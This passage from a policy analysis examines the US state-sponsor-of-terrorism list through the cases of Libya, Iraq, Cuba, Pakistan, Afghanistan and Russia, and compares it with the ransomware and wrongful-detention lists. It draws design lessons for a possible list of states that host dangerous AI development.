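Their article appeared in early 2006, before the assurances were most severely tested. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, who was killed that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already argued in March that the weapons deal was a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. The NATO intervention had other causes, chiefly Qaddafi's violence against the uprising. But any government now considering a similar deal knows that Qaddafi was overthrown after making his.

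In *Dissuading State Support of Terrorism*, Collins compared Libya's support for terrorism before and after each kind of pressure. After the American air strikes and unilateral sanctions of 1986, Libya supported fewer attacks, but they killed many more people. After the UN sanctions of 1992, Libya essentially dismantled its support for terrorism, and over the following decade nobody linked it to an attack on Americans. Collins concluded that sanctions backed by many countries had worked where force and American sanctions had failed.

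The timing supports this conclusion, but the comparison rests on a few events. Two airliner bombings, in 1988 and 1989, killed about 440 people and account for much of the rise in deaths. "Dismantled" may also be too strong, because Libya did not expel the Abu Nidal organisation, a violent Palestinian group, until 1999. Libya also lost a powerful ally when the Soviet Union collapsed, just before the UN sanctions began. Still, Schweitzer (2004), in *Neutralizing Terrorism-Sponsoring States*, also credited diplomacy and internationally coordinated sanctions. Schwartz thought that UN attention had restrained Libya even as countries enforced the sanctions less carefully.

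### How much the list contributed

The terrorism list is not a main factor in any of these explanations. Libya had been on the list for nine years when its agents bombed Pan Am Flight 103. The American measures that hurt Libya's economy most were an oil embargo in 1982 and a general trade ban in 1986, and the President could have imposed both even if Libya had not been listed.

The Lockerbie settlement gives a rough idea of what removal was worth to Libya. A fifth of the money depended on removal from the list, two-fifths on the end of UN sanctions, and two-fifths on the end of American economic sanctions. The parties negotiated the split privately, so it does not measure how much economic harm the listing and each set of sanctions did. But if Libya had cared most about the list, its lawyers would probably have tied more of the money to it.

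Libya's last 21 months on the list are also informative because the United States had already lifted most of its other sanctions. During that time Libya settled its dispute with Saudi Arabia, but let the deadline for the last Lockerbie payment pass and then refused to pay. It had made its largest concessions earlier, under much heavier pressure.

Meghan O'Sullivan's book *Shrewd Sanctions* (2003) examines the sanctions on Iran, Iraq, Libya and Sudan, all of which were on the terrorism list when she wrote. She argued that a government should match its sanctions to a definite goal and combine them with other policies. Sanctions meant to change a policy need a believable promise of relief, while sanctions meant to contain a country can stay in place for as long as they keep it weak. The terrorism list fits this advice poorly because it attaches much the same penalties to every government, and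 because the conditions for relief can change along the way, as they did for Sudan.

A list might also work by deterring governments that never appear on it. This is hard to test, because a government that was deterred looks the same as one that never intended to support terrorism. Peed (2005), in *Blacklisting as Foreign Policy*, noted that the list had barely changed since 1993. That could mean other governments were avoiding support for terrorism for fear of being listed, or that the United States was reluctant to list them.

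### Statistical evidence

No published statistical study appears to isolate the effect of listing a state. A convincing one would be hard to produce, because only eight governments have ever been listed and most of them were under other sanctions at the same time.

There is more evidence on the separate, longer US list of terrorist groups. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Why the “Terrorist” Label Helps Some Groups and Hurts Others*, the political scientist Brian Phillips found that a listed group's attacks fell the following year if it operated in a country that was allied with the United States or had similar alliances. Elsewhere, listing had no clear effect or attacks rose slightly. A likely reason is that allied governments help cut off a group's money. The finding is about armed groups, so it is only suggestive for states, but it agrees with the Libyan evidence that penalties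 work better when other countries join in.

The closest study of states is *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, by Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues. It counts 25 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which governments threatened sanctions against countries hosting international terrorists. The governments imposed sanctions in 15 of these cases and got a positive result in four of the 15, each time alongside a threat or use of military force. These figures may understate what sanctions can do, because a country that gives in to a threat never has sanctions imposed on it. They also cover sanctions in general rather than the terrorism list.

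Bapat and colleagues distinguished a sponsor, which helps terrorists deliberately, from a host, which would like to stop them but is too weak. Punishing a sponsor makes sense, but punishing a weak host makes it even less able to act. If other governments therefore punish only sponsors, every sponsor has a reason to pretend to be a weak host, and outsiders have to judge from how capable the state is. Bapat and colleagues' model predicts that they will mostly punish countries of middling strength, because very weak states are probably telling the truth and strong ones are too valuable as trading partners to punish.

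A government accused of hosting dangerous AI work could make a similar excuse, that it lacked the experts or legal powers to control a private developer. The excuse would be true in only some countries, so a listing government would need to check it before deciding between penalties and help.

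## Iraq, Cuba and the states never listed

The terrorism list reflects American foreign policy as well as governments' conduct. Iraq's and Cuba's status has followed shifts in that policy more closely than changes in their support for terrorism. The United States has also never listed several governments with well-documented ties to terrorists.

### Iraq

The Reagan administration dropped Iraq from the list in February 1982. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the United States did not want Iran to win. The official reason was that Iraq's record on terrorism had improved. Noel Koch, who ran the Defense Department's counterterrorism programmes at the time, later told the Washington Post that "no one had any doubts" about Saddam Hussein's continued involvement with terrorism. Peed recounts that, according to Koch, the real reason was to help Iraq in the war.

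The evidence supports Koch. Iraq was sheltering Abu Nidal, the leader of one of the most violent Palestinian groups of the period. In June 1982 the group's gunmen shot and badly wounded Israel's ambassador in London, and reports implicated Iraqi intelligence agents. US documents that emerged years later showed that secretaries of state under Reagan and George H. W. Bush knew Iraq was still supporting and harbouring terrorists.

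The best defence of removing Iraq from the list is that it expelled Abu Nidal in late 1983, when it was trying to improve relations with the United States. But Iraq later sheltered Abu Abbas, whose faction hijacked the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985 and killed an American passenger.

Leaving the list made Iraq eligible for billions of dollars in agricultural credits and for sensitive technology. Peed argues that this help contributed to Iraq's chemical weapons and eventually to two American wars against it. That seems to put too much blame on one decision, because Iraq also bought chemical-weapons equipment from European companies. One definite legal effect of the removal was that officials no longer had to notify Congress before approving large exports that could help the Iraqi military.

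The United States relisted Iraq on 13 September 1990, six weeks after the invasion of Kuwait. An invasion by a regular army is not terrorism under the definition in the annual-report law. Iraq's sheltering of Palestinian armed groups gave the Secretary of State a legal basis for the listing, but that basis had existed for years while the United States was seeking better relations with Iraq.

By 2002 Saddam's government was openly paying the families of Palestinian suicide bombers. The evidence that it took part in the September 11 attacks, its most serious alleged offence, was far weaker. In 2003 a federal judge in New York nevertheless found "satisfactory" evidence that Iraq had materially supported al-Qaeda in the attacks. Iraq had not appeared in court, and the judge had heard only two days of testimony. The 9/11 Commission reported the next year that it had found no evidence that Iraq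 cooperated with al-Qaeda in attacking the United States.

American-led forces overthrew Saddam in April 2003, but Iraq stayed on the list until October 2004. The United States and its allies governed the country for more than a year of that time. Congress had allowed President George W. Bush to waive the penalties, so the delay probably did little harm.

### Cuba's first listing and removal

The United States listed Cuba on 1 March 1982, within weeks of dropping Iraq. Cuba was arming and training left-wing guerrillas in Latin America, so the listing had a factual basis. Cuba's support for these groups dwindled after the Soviet Union collapsed and its subsidies to Cuba's economy ended.

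Cuba stayed on the list for more than two decades after that. Michael Sheehan, the State Department's coordinator for counterterrorism under President Clinton, complained in 2000 that groups in Congress made Cuba difficult to remove. He had told people there what to do if their problem with Cuba was human rights: "get your own sanctions, don't use mine".

In December 2014 President Obama announced that the United States would restore diplomatic relations with Cuba and that the State Department had begun reviewing the country's listing. A finding that Cuba still sponsored terrorism would then have been very awkward. On 14 April 2015 Obama told Congress that Cuba had met the six-month test (*Certification of Rescission of Cuba's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, 2015), and Cuba came off the list on 29 May.

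Secretary of State Mike Pompeo relisted Cuba on 12 January 2021, eight days before President Trump's first term ended. President Biden could then reverse the designation only by certifying Cuba's good conduct to Congress.

### Fugitives and guerrilla negotiators

Pompeo based his case mainly on two groups of people living in Cuba: fugitives from American justice and leaders of the National Liberation Army (ELN), a Colombian guerrilla group.

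More than 70 American fugitives were believed to be in Cuba in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. The best known was Joanne Chesimard, also called Assata Shakur, a member of the Black Liberation Army who escaped from prison in 1979 while serving a life sentence for the murder of a New Jersey state trooper. Cuba gave her asylum, and she died in Havana in September 2025. The United States argues that a government which protects people guilty of political violence supports that violence, and that Cuba could have ended the problem at any time by sending the fugitives home.

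Cuba's defenders reply that asylum for someone who killed a policeman in New Jersey is not obviously support for *international* terrorism, and that many of the other fugitives had nothing to do with terrorism. They also point to Luis Posada Carriles, an anti-Castro militant whom Cuba accused of planning the 1976 bombing of a Cuban airliner that killed 73 people. Posada denied it, and lived in Florida until his death in 2018. The comparison shows a double standard but does not answer the charge against Cuba. A better objection is that many of the fugitives had already been in Cuba for decades when the United States took the country off the list in 2015, so their presence cannot explain why it went back on in 2021.

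The ELN leaders had come to Havana for peace talks with the Colombian government. In January 2019 the group bombed a police academy in Bogotá and killed 22 people. Colombia's president, Iván Duque, ended the talks and demanded that Cuba hand over the ELN negotiators. Cuba refused, citing a protocol signed by the previous Colombian government that guaranteed them safe passage home if the talks failed.

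The strongest case against Cuba is that an active terrorist group's commanders lived there for years, beyond the reach of the police, while their fighters kept killing people. But Cuba was hosting them because Colombia had asked it to. Norway, also a guarantor of the talks, agreed that the protocol applied. If a mediator arrests the negotiators when talks fail, few armed groups will send negotiators again.

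Cuba has the stronger argument, particularly since August 2022, when Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, suspended the arrest warrants so that talks could resume. By then the dispute had largely ended between Colombia and Cuba, the two countries most directly involved, but the United States kept Cuba on its list.

The case also matters for AI because a government might agree to host a risky project so that it could supervise the work or persuade the developers to accept inspections. From abroad, that could look much like sheltering the developers. A list that penalised hosting regardless of its purpose would discourage the states most willing to help.

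In May 2024 the State Department stopped labeling Cuba as "not cooperating fully" with American efforts against terrorism, but kept it on the list of state sponsors. Sudan had been in the same position twenty years earlier. Peed observed then that the department had not explained how a country could sponsor terrorism while cooperating fully against it. The Trump administration restored Cuba's "not cooperating fully" label in May 2025, which removed the contradiction.

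### January 2025

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden certified in *Report with Respect to the Proposed Recission of Cuba's Designation* (2025) that Cuba met the six-month test. The certification repeated the statutory formula that Obama had used and gave no evidence. According to China Daily's *Biden administration delists Cuba as state sponsor of terrorism* (2025), officials told reporters that an assessment had found no credible evidence that Cuba was still supporting terrorism.

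Madhani, Long and colleagues (2025) reported in *Biden to lift Cuba's state sponsor of terrorism designation* that the certification was also part of a deal to free prisoners, and the Miami Herald (2025) reported that the Vatican had brokered the deal. Cuba announced the same day that it would gradually release 553 people. As with North Korea in 2008, a president was offering a certification about terrorism in exchange for something unrelated to terrorism.

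Because of the 45-day notice period, Cuba could not leave the list before 28 February. President Trump took office on 20 January and revoked the certification that day. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancelled 78 of Biden's actions at once and made no finding about Cuba's conduct. Trump did not need to make one because the 2021 designation was still in force. Cuba never left the list, although some news reports said that Biden had "delisted" it and Trump had relisted it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Cuba Policy* (2025) concluded that Cuba would remain on the list unless the executive branch restarted the removal process.

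A human rights group cited in the same report said Cuba had released 171 political prisoners by 20 January. The Cuban government said in March that it had freed all 553. It described the releases as its own decision, so it may not have seen them as part of an exchange. But any other listed government could see that Cuba had done what the United States wanted and received nothing lasting in return. A state that negotiates with an outgoing president has to expect this, because the notice period gives the next president time to cancel its removal from the list.

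Congress has not settled the matter either. A House bill introduced in early 2025, H.R. 450, would forbid removing Cuba from the list until the President determined that a transitional government was in place. Cuba could then end all support for terrorism and still not qualify for removal. A Senate bill, S. 136, would instead repeal the laws behind the trade embargo.

### Cuba in late 2026

Cuba was still on the list in early December 2026, and the official case against it had grown. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Marco Rubio cited Cuban support for armed groups in Colombia and ties to Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran. He also cited Russian and Chinese intelligence sites in Cuba, which may threaten the United States but have no obvious connection to terrorism.

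In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on a state-owned Cuban bank, alleging that it had provided financial services to an Iranian bank, according to The National's *Marco Rubio accuses Cuba of helping Iran and other 'malign actors'* (2026). Rubio also called Cuba an "outpost" for terrorist groups. The allegation about the bank is closer to the list's purpose than the older allegations, since Iran finances several armed groups. But serving an Iranian bank would amount to supporting terrorism only if the money helped such a group.

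Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, had already rejected Rubio's accusations in June. He argued that the listing rests on political criteria rather than evidence, according to Morning Star's *Cuba rejects US accusations of being a state sponsor of terrorism*. Rodríguez has an obvious interest in saying so, but Sheehan had made much the same complaint as a State Department official.

The Trump administration's aims in Cuba now go well beyond terrorism. On 23 October Rubio called on people seeking change in Cuba to work with the CIA, and Trump told a rally that the United States would "take care of Cuba" after dealing with Iran (Erickson and Singh 2026, *Marco Rubio calls on those seeking change in Cuba*). Trump also spoke of sending Rubio to finish a deal. Cuba's top diplomat in Washington said the two governments were in contact but had not begun formal negotiations (The Jerusalem Post,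 *Cuba denies formal US negotiations as Donald Trump tightens pressure on Havana*).

Cuba's leaders lack the assurances about their survival that Libya's had, so the prospect of leaving the list gives them little reason to change.

### Pakistan

Pakistan has probably had closer ties to terrorist groups than some of the governments on the list. Its military intelligence service supported guerrillas fighting Indian rule in Kashmir and helped the Taliban take power in Afghanistan in the 1990s. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, told the Senate that the Haqqani network, which was attacking American troops in Afghanistan, acted as an arm of that service.

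The United States once came close to listing Pakistan, hinting in December 1992 that it might do so over Kashmir. By January, Pakistan had ordered the closure of Afghan guerrilla groups' offices in the country, ending a fifteen-year relationship with them. Peed treats this as evidence that a warning can work, and adds that Pakistan later sent soldiers on a dangerous UN mission in Somalia and helped catch Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

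The office closures are good evidence because they followed the threat quickly. The rest is less convincing, since Pakistani peacekeepers first arrived in Somalia in September 1992, before the warning, and Yousef was arrested more than two years after it. Pakistan also continued to support Kashmiri fighters and soon began helping the Taliban. The threat seems to have produced a quick, visible concession without changing the underlying policy.

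In 2000 the National Commission on Terrorism, a ten-member bipartisan body that Congress had created after the 1998 embassy bombings, proposed pressuring Pakistan without listing it. The commission wanted the President to use the milder "not cooperating fully" category to warn governments that might later be listed, and as an intermediate step for governments coming off the list. It named Pakistan and Greece as candidates for this category. Until then, the United States had applied it only to the seven listed sponsors and Afghanistan.

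The September 11 attacks made listing Pakistan much harder, because the United States needed its roads and airspace to fight in Afghanistan. In 2004 the United States made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American arms. Listing would have banned those sales. Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, and officials had to consider that a break in relations might reduce American influence over how safely it kept them. These were serious reasons not to list Pakistan, but they had no bearing on whether it supported terrorism.

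### Afghanistan under the Taliban

Afghanistan was never on the list, though it was arguably as clear a case of sanctuary as any. The Taliban ruled most of the country from 1996 to 2001 and sheltered Osama bin Laden while al-Qaeda planned the embassy bombings and the September 11 attacks.

The United States did not list Afghanistan under the Taliban because the statutes apply to a country whose government has supported terrorism. It did not recognize the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, and officials worried that a listing would imply that it did. The National Commission on Terrorism recommended listing Afghanistan anyway. The Clinton administration relied on other measures, imposing sanctions on the Taliban by executive order in July 1999 and winning UN sanctions that October.

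The Taliban therefore did not escape punishment, and one more penalty would probably not have made them give up bin Laden. Afghanistan's absence from the list mattered more in court. Afghanistan was the natural country for September 11 families to sue, as Peed notes, but it kept its immunity because it was not listed. Some families sued Iraq, which was on the list.

The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021. The United States put the country on a separate list for wrongful detention in 2026, so uncertainty over recognition need not prevent a listing if the law provides for such cases. An AI host-state list would also have to cover territories with disputed governments, since they might attract developers trying to avoid regulation.

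### Russia

Demands to list Russia grew after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In July, without a dissenting vote, the Senate passed a nonbinding resolution urging the Secretary of State to list Russia. Members of both chambers also introduced bills to do so. President Biden answered "no" in September when a reporter asked whether Russia should be on the list.

Russia's secret operations are a stronger ground for listing it than its missile attacks on Ukrainian cities, which supporters of listing often cite. The missile attacks may be war crimes, but they fit the list poorly because, like Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, they are the open acts of a regular army. In 2018 Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former spy living in England, and the discarded poison later killed a woman who came across it. The State Department had relisted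 North Korea only months earlier, partly over a nerve-agent killing. The department has never given a convincing reason for treating the two countries differently.

The Biden administration objected that listing Russia could delay food exports and humanitarian aid, and could weaken Ukraine's position in future negotiations. The worry about food was reasonable even though the law allows food sales, because many banks and shipping firms avoid even lawful business with listed countries. Listing would also let American victims sue Russia and try to collect from its frozen assets, which Ukraine's allies wanted to use for Ukraine. Opponents could add that sanctions on Russia were already so heavy that listing it would add little economic pressure.

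Supporters of listing Russia answered that the label would carry moral weight that ordinary sanctions lack. In October 2025 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a listing bill that focused on the Ukrainian children Russia had taken, but Russia was still not on the list in December 2026.

A broader bill that does not depend on the terrorism list has advanced further. Senators from both parties introduced the Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026 on 14 July to cut Russia's income for the war through sanctions and tariffs, according to *US Senate Unveils Revised Russia Sanctions Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026). The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 11 on 7 August. *Russia sanctions bill passes Senate* (Ewing and Ward, 2026) said that it would give the White House more leverage over Russia but might face difficulty in the House. A purpose-built law lets Congress choose the penalties, whereas a designation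 would have imposed all the penalties attached to the list, including exposure to lawsuits.

### The case against a political list

Peed's general criticism is that Congress has attached automatic legal consequences to a decision that depends on politics. Each new penalty makes it harder to list a friendly government, so the Secretary has to be more political in choosing whom to list. The list then becomes less accurate and changes less often. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia both fit this account well, and the Saudi case also shows how the problem affects individuals.

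Scott Nelson, an American, said that Saudi jailers had tortured him. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that Saudi Arabia was immune from his suit. Congress created a terrorism exception three years later, but it would not have helped him because Saudi Arabia was not on the list. A woman in Florida, however, won $7 million from Cuba, which was on the list, after discovering that her husband had been a Cuban spy. When an American woman sued Libya over her alleged mistreatment there, Libya argued that it made no difference to a torture victim whether the guard was Saudi or Libyan. The court rejected this as a constitutional argument because it found the list rationally related to preventing terrorism, but the argument is still hard to answer as a complaint about fairness.

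Paul Pillar, a former CIA counterterrorism official, had made related criticisms in *Terrorism and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2001), which Peed draws on heavily. Pillar called the list "the atomic bomb of counterterrorist diplomacy", too destructive to use against most governments. He also thought it politically hard to make any friendly gesture towards a government that officials had spent years calling evil. His explanation covers both why allies stay off the list and why old enemies stay on it.

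In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005), the political scientist Daniel Byman described a different gap. A passive sponsor knowingly lets a group raise money, recruit or take shelter on its territory but does not help it directly. Its leaders may sympathise with the group or see little to gain from confronting it. Byman argued that such tolerance can matter as much to terrorists as active support. His examples included Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Greece, and he noted that the United States itself had long tolerated fundraising for the Irish Republican Army.

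Peed proposed three reforms. The first was the National Commission's two-level list. The second was to let the President choose penalties from a menu, partly because sanctions often fail. In the study he cites, only 24 per cent of sanctions begun between 1973 and 1990 achieved even part of their aim. The third was an independent body to recommend which states to list. The Secretary would still make the decision but would have to explain any disagreement with the body.

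Peed modeled the independent body on the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. The commission had repeatedly urged the State Department to name Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as serious violators, but the department's 2003 list included neither. Later events make the model look better than it did in Peed's account. The department named Saudi Arabia in September 2004 and Pakistan in 2018 but waived the penalties for both, which shows that it was willing to make an unwelcome finding about a partner when the finding did not force it to act.

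### The case for discretion

Defenders of the present system can reply that a list is useful in bargaining only if officials can choose when to use it. If the law required the Secretary to list every sponsor, the United States could not have offered Pakistan a chance to change in 1992. It might also have had to cut off arms to Pakistan during a war in a neighboring country. A government also has more reason to make concessions if a president can reward them quickly, without waiting for a commission to agree. Foreign policy has several aims, and a Secretary should not pursue one and ignore the rest.

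This is a good argument for discretion over timing and penalties, but a much weaker one for discretion over the facts. In 1982 the United States could have told Congress that Iraq still supported terrorists but that an Iranian victory would be worse, and asked for authority to help Iraq anyway. Dropping Iraq from the list hid that choice. It also showed other governments that the United States would overlook terrorism for a useful partner, which weakens the threat that gives the list its bargaining value.

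An AI list could separate the two decisions from the start. Technical experts would publish a finding on whether a state hosted dangerous work, and political leaders would decide how to respond. Allies could then appear on the list without an automatic break in trade. But a host state with powerful allies might come to tolerate the finding, as Saudi Arabia has tolerated its place on the religious-freedom list.

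## Two attempts to copy the list, for ransomware and wrongful detention

American politicians have tried to copy the terrorism list for two other kinds of harm. A list of states that shelter ransomware gangs would have carried the same penalties as the terrorism list, but Congress left it out of the final law. A list of states that wrongfully detain Americans became law in December 2025, but listing a state only starts a review of possible penalties.

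### The ransomware proposals

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut its pipeline for several days. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government had taken part, but that the attackers were in Russia and its government had some responsibility to deal with them.

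That August, Senators Marco Rubio, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, introduced the Sanction and Stop Ransomware Act. It would have required the Secretary of State to designate governments that supported ransomware schemes, and the President to penalise them like state sponsors of terrorism. The bill did not pass.

The Senate Intelligence Committee revived the idea in June 2024 as section 513 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). In July Rubio and Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic chairman, filed the same proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Congressional Record (2024) printed the full text.

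Section 513 covered any government that had provided support for ransomware schemes, "including by providing safe haven for individuals engaged in such schemes". This test was broader than the terrorism list's because it did not require repeated support and expressly included shelter. The section did not define "safe haven" or require the government to know about the hackers, so a Secretary could have applied it to a country whose police were merely too weak to catch them.

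The Secretary would have had to make designations within 180 days and then every year, but only after determining that a government supported ransomware. Two required reports would have made that decision awkward to avoid: one by intelligence officials on the gangs' relationships with governments, and one published by the Secretary on which countries the attacks came from.

The President would then have had to impose "the sanctions and penalties imposed with respect to a state sponsor of terrorism". Section 513 had no waiver of its own and no procedure for removing a country. The waivers in the terrorism statutes might have applied, and a country might have come off the list if the Secretary did not name it again the next year, but the text was unclear on both points.

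It was also unclear whether a designated state would lose its sovereign immunity. Even if it did, most ransomware victims would have gained little. The terrorism exception covers only injury and death, so a company that had paid a ransom could not have used it.

Congress passed the intelligence act in December 2024 as part of the annual defence law. The final version kept related sections on ransomware but not the designation, and no ransomware list appears to have become law since. Nobody appears to have explained the omission publicly, but one likely reason is that a Secretary who applied the designation honestly would probably have had to start with Russia. The bill named 18 ransomware groups as hostile foreign cyber actors, and several of the best known, including Conti and LockBit, had strong links to Russia. Designating Russia would have imposed the penalties that the Biden administration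 had refused to impose over Ukraine.

The United States had already got some help from Russia without a list. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested alleged members of the gang REvil, saying it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia was massing troops near Ukraine at the time and may have wanted something to bargain with. The cooperation ended after the invasion. Still, the arrests support the main premise of a host-state list, which is that a government can often stop a private group on its territory when it chooses to.

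Ransomware is a closer parallel to AI than terrorism is. Private groups do the work on computers, the victims are mostly abroad, and the host government may do nothing more than leave the groups alone. But the parallel is imperfect, because ransomware, like terrorism, is already a crime in most countries and has known victims.

### The wrongful-detention order and Act

Wrongful detention is when a foreign country holds an American unlawfully or unfairly, often to get something from the United States. The Levinson Act of 2020 set out how the Secretary of State decides whether a detention is wrongful. The President already had a separate statutory power to sanction the individuals responsible.

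On 5 September 2025 President Trump created a list of countries through Executive Order 14348, which appears in the Federal Register as *Strengthening Efforts To Protect U.S. Nationals From Wrongful Detention Abroad* (2025). Congress put a similar list into statute on 18 December with the Countering Wrongful Detention Act of 2025. PolicyRisk's *Designation of a foreign country as a State Sponsor* reproduces the enacted text. The Secretary may list a country that has supported or directly engaged in the wrongful detention of an American, on any of four grounds:

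- The detention took place in that country.
- The government, or an entity organised under a foreign country's laws, did not free the person within 30 days of official notice from the State Department.
- The government's actions show that it is responsible for the detention, complicit in it or materially supporting it.
- A state or non-state actor there poses a serious enough risk to Americans abroad.

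The opening condition limits the first and fourth grounds, which look very wide on their own. A country where a criminal gang kidnaps an American should not qualify unless the country itself supported or engaged in the detention. The executive order has no 30-day deadline, but it includes a ground that Congress left out, a pattern of wrongfully detaining citizens of other countries in cases where the United States has a national interest.

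The Secretary must consult six congressional committees before listing a country. Within seven days after the listing, the Secretary must tell them which grounds apply, justify the decision and describe any action taken in response. The State Department must also keep the list on a public website. The U.S. Senate's *Countering Wrongful Detention Act of 2025* (2025), as James Risch and Chris Coons introduced it, would have required a report seven days before a listing. The final version sets no minimum period for consultation, so a Secretary can still act quickly.

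Once a country is listed, the Secretary must review the powers the government already has, including financial sanctions, visa bans, export controls and limits on aid. The review must also consider putting the country on the terrorism list. But the Secretary can finish the review without imposing any penalty. The Foley Foundation, which campaigns for Americans held abroad, welcomed the Act but urged officials to make the review strong and "outcome-driven", which suggests that it saw the same weakness.

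The order also lets the Secretary consider banning the use of US passports for travel to a listed country. Congress was more cautious. The original Senate bill included a travel restriction among the penalties to review, but the enacted version calls only for a plan, and an accompanying rule protects Americans' freedom to travel. The order relies on older passport law, so a ban remains possible. A ban would directly restrict American travellers, although it could also leave a hostile government with fewer people to seize.

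The order and the Act have different tests for leaving the list. Under the order, a government must free the Americans it wrongfully holds, change its leadership or policies, and give credible assurances about the future, unless the President directs the Secretary to remove it. Under the Act, the Secretary can remove a country after certifying that it has done any one of four things: freed its detainees, helped to free hostages, changed its leadership or policies, or given assurances. The Secretary can therefore remove a country that has given assurances but still holds Americans.

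Neither text removes sovereign immunity. Congress asked the Secretary only to assess whether victims should be able to seize the assets of listed states.

### Iran and Afghanistan

Rubio, who had proposed the ransomware list as a senator, made the first wrongful-detention listings as Secretary of State. He listed Iran on 27 February 2026. In a statement reproduced in *Iran Designated as a State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention* (Iran Watch, 2026), he threatened a passport ban and said that Iran "could end this designation" by freeing unjustly detained Americans and taking no more hostages.

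When the United States listed Iran, it was also pressing the country for a nuclear deal and threatening military action, as Hansler reported in *Trump administration designates Iran as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran the next day, so the listing had no time to work on its own. It also added little economic pressure, since Iran was already on the terrorism list and under many other sanctions.

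In July Iran let a US-Iranian woman leave after keeping her in the country for more than a year. Iran had accused her of espionage, according to CBS News' *U.S. citizen departs Iran after being barred from leaving* (2026), and her lawyer called the allegations bogus. Trump thanked Iran for a gesture of goodwill, as Reuters reported in *US ‘appreciates’ Iran’s release of American citizen* (2026). Her release is almost no evidence of the list's effect, because so much else had happened between the two governments since February.

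Afghanistan is a better test. Rubio listed it on 9 March and demanded that the Taliban free Dennis Coyle, an academic they had held since January 2025, and Mahmood Habibi, an Afghan-American businessman, according to CBS News' *Trump administration designates Afghanistan as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*. The Taliban freed Coyle on 24 March. An American official said the listing had helped pressure them, and officials said the United States had traded nothing for him, according to Hansler's *US citizen imprisoned in Afghanistan is freed after more than a year*.

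The Taliban gave a different account. They said Coyle's mother had asked for an Eid al-Fitr pardon and Afghanistan's supreme court had decided he had served long enough, according to Reuters' *Afghan Taliban releases American detainee Coyle after US censure* (2026). WDEF's *Taliban releases U.S. citizen Dennis Coyle* reported that a senior Taliban official said the two sides had been talking since the last week of February, which would mean the talks began before the listing. Both governments had reasons to tell the story as they did. The listing may have hastened a release already under discussion, but one case is not enough to show that it did.

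Releases were also common before the list had any countries on it. On the day Rubio listed Afghanistan, the US hostage envoy, Adam Boehler, said the administration had helped bring home 175 people, including 100 Americans, since January 2025. The first country had been listed only ten days earlier, so that listing could not have caused most of these releases. In August 2026 Russia, which Congress had asked Rubio to consider listing, freed the Marine veteran Robert Gilman because of serious concerns about his health, according to *US Marine veteran Robert Gilman arrives in US after release from detention* (Hansler, 2026).

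The United States kept Afghanistan on the list after Coyle's release because it still sought the return of Habibi and Paul Overby, an American author. Overby was last seen near the Afghan border in 2014, seven years before the Taliban retook power, and the United States was asking for his remains (Sobhan, *Afghanistan*, 2026). The Taliban deny holding Habibi, who disappeared in Kabul in 2022. They repeated the denial in August, while the FBI was offering up to $5 million for information (Pajhwok Afghan News, *Afghanistan hold no prisoner named Mahmoud Shah Habibi*, 2026).

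If the Taliban are lying about Habibi, they can end that part of the dispute by freeing him, but if they are telling the truth, they cannot meet the demand. A state wrongly accused of hosting a secret AI project would also be unable to comply, because it would have no such project to shut down.

The penalties have mostly remained threats. In March American officials were considering a passport ban for Afghanistan, but the United States does not appear to have since imposed any penalty specifically because of either listing. Radio Azadi's Pashto-language service (2026) reported that in early October the State Department was still warning of severe sanctions on countries that wrongfully detain Americans, and that Afghanistan was still on the list.

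### The three designs compared

| | Terrorism list | Ransomware list (section 513, never enacted) | Wrongful-detention list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Repeated support for international terrorism | Any support for ransomware schemes, including safe haven | Support for, or direct engagement in, the wrongful detention of an American |
| Automatic penalties | Yes, though officials can relax most of them | Yes, the same as for the terrorism list | None, only a review of existing powers |
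| Exit | The President certifies a change of government or six months without support, plus assurances | No procedure | The Secretary certifies one of four things under the Act, or the President directs removal under the order |
| Sovereign immunity | Lost for certain acts | Unclear | Kept |

The terrorism list's procedure is easy to copy. The first wrongful-detention listing came less than six months after Trump's order, because the order relied on powers the government already had. A president could probably create an AI host-state list the same way, without waiting for Congress. But an executive order could not remove a state's immunity from lawsuits, and the next president could revoke the order.

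The automatic penalties have been harder to copy. Congress dropped the ransomware list, which would have imposed them, and enacted the wrongful detention list, which left penalties to the Secretary. Two cases are not enough to prove that the automatic penalties made the difference, especially since the ransomware list would have forced a decision about Russia. But the pattern fits Peed's argument that automatic penalties make officials reluctant to list important countries.

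Peed also expected a menu of penalties to make the list more accurate, but the wrongful-detention list gives little support for that so far. Congress asked Rubio to consider Afghanistan, Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. He listed the first two, and no third listing appears to have followed by early December 2026. CNN's *Detained Americans Fast Facts* (2026) showed in July that China was still holding at least one American, the scientist Youlin Chen. Rubio could have listed China without imposing any sanctions, but the label itself would have damaged relations with a major trading partner. Optional penalties reduce the damage to relations from listing a powerful AI host state, but they do not eliminate it.

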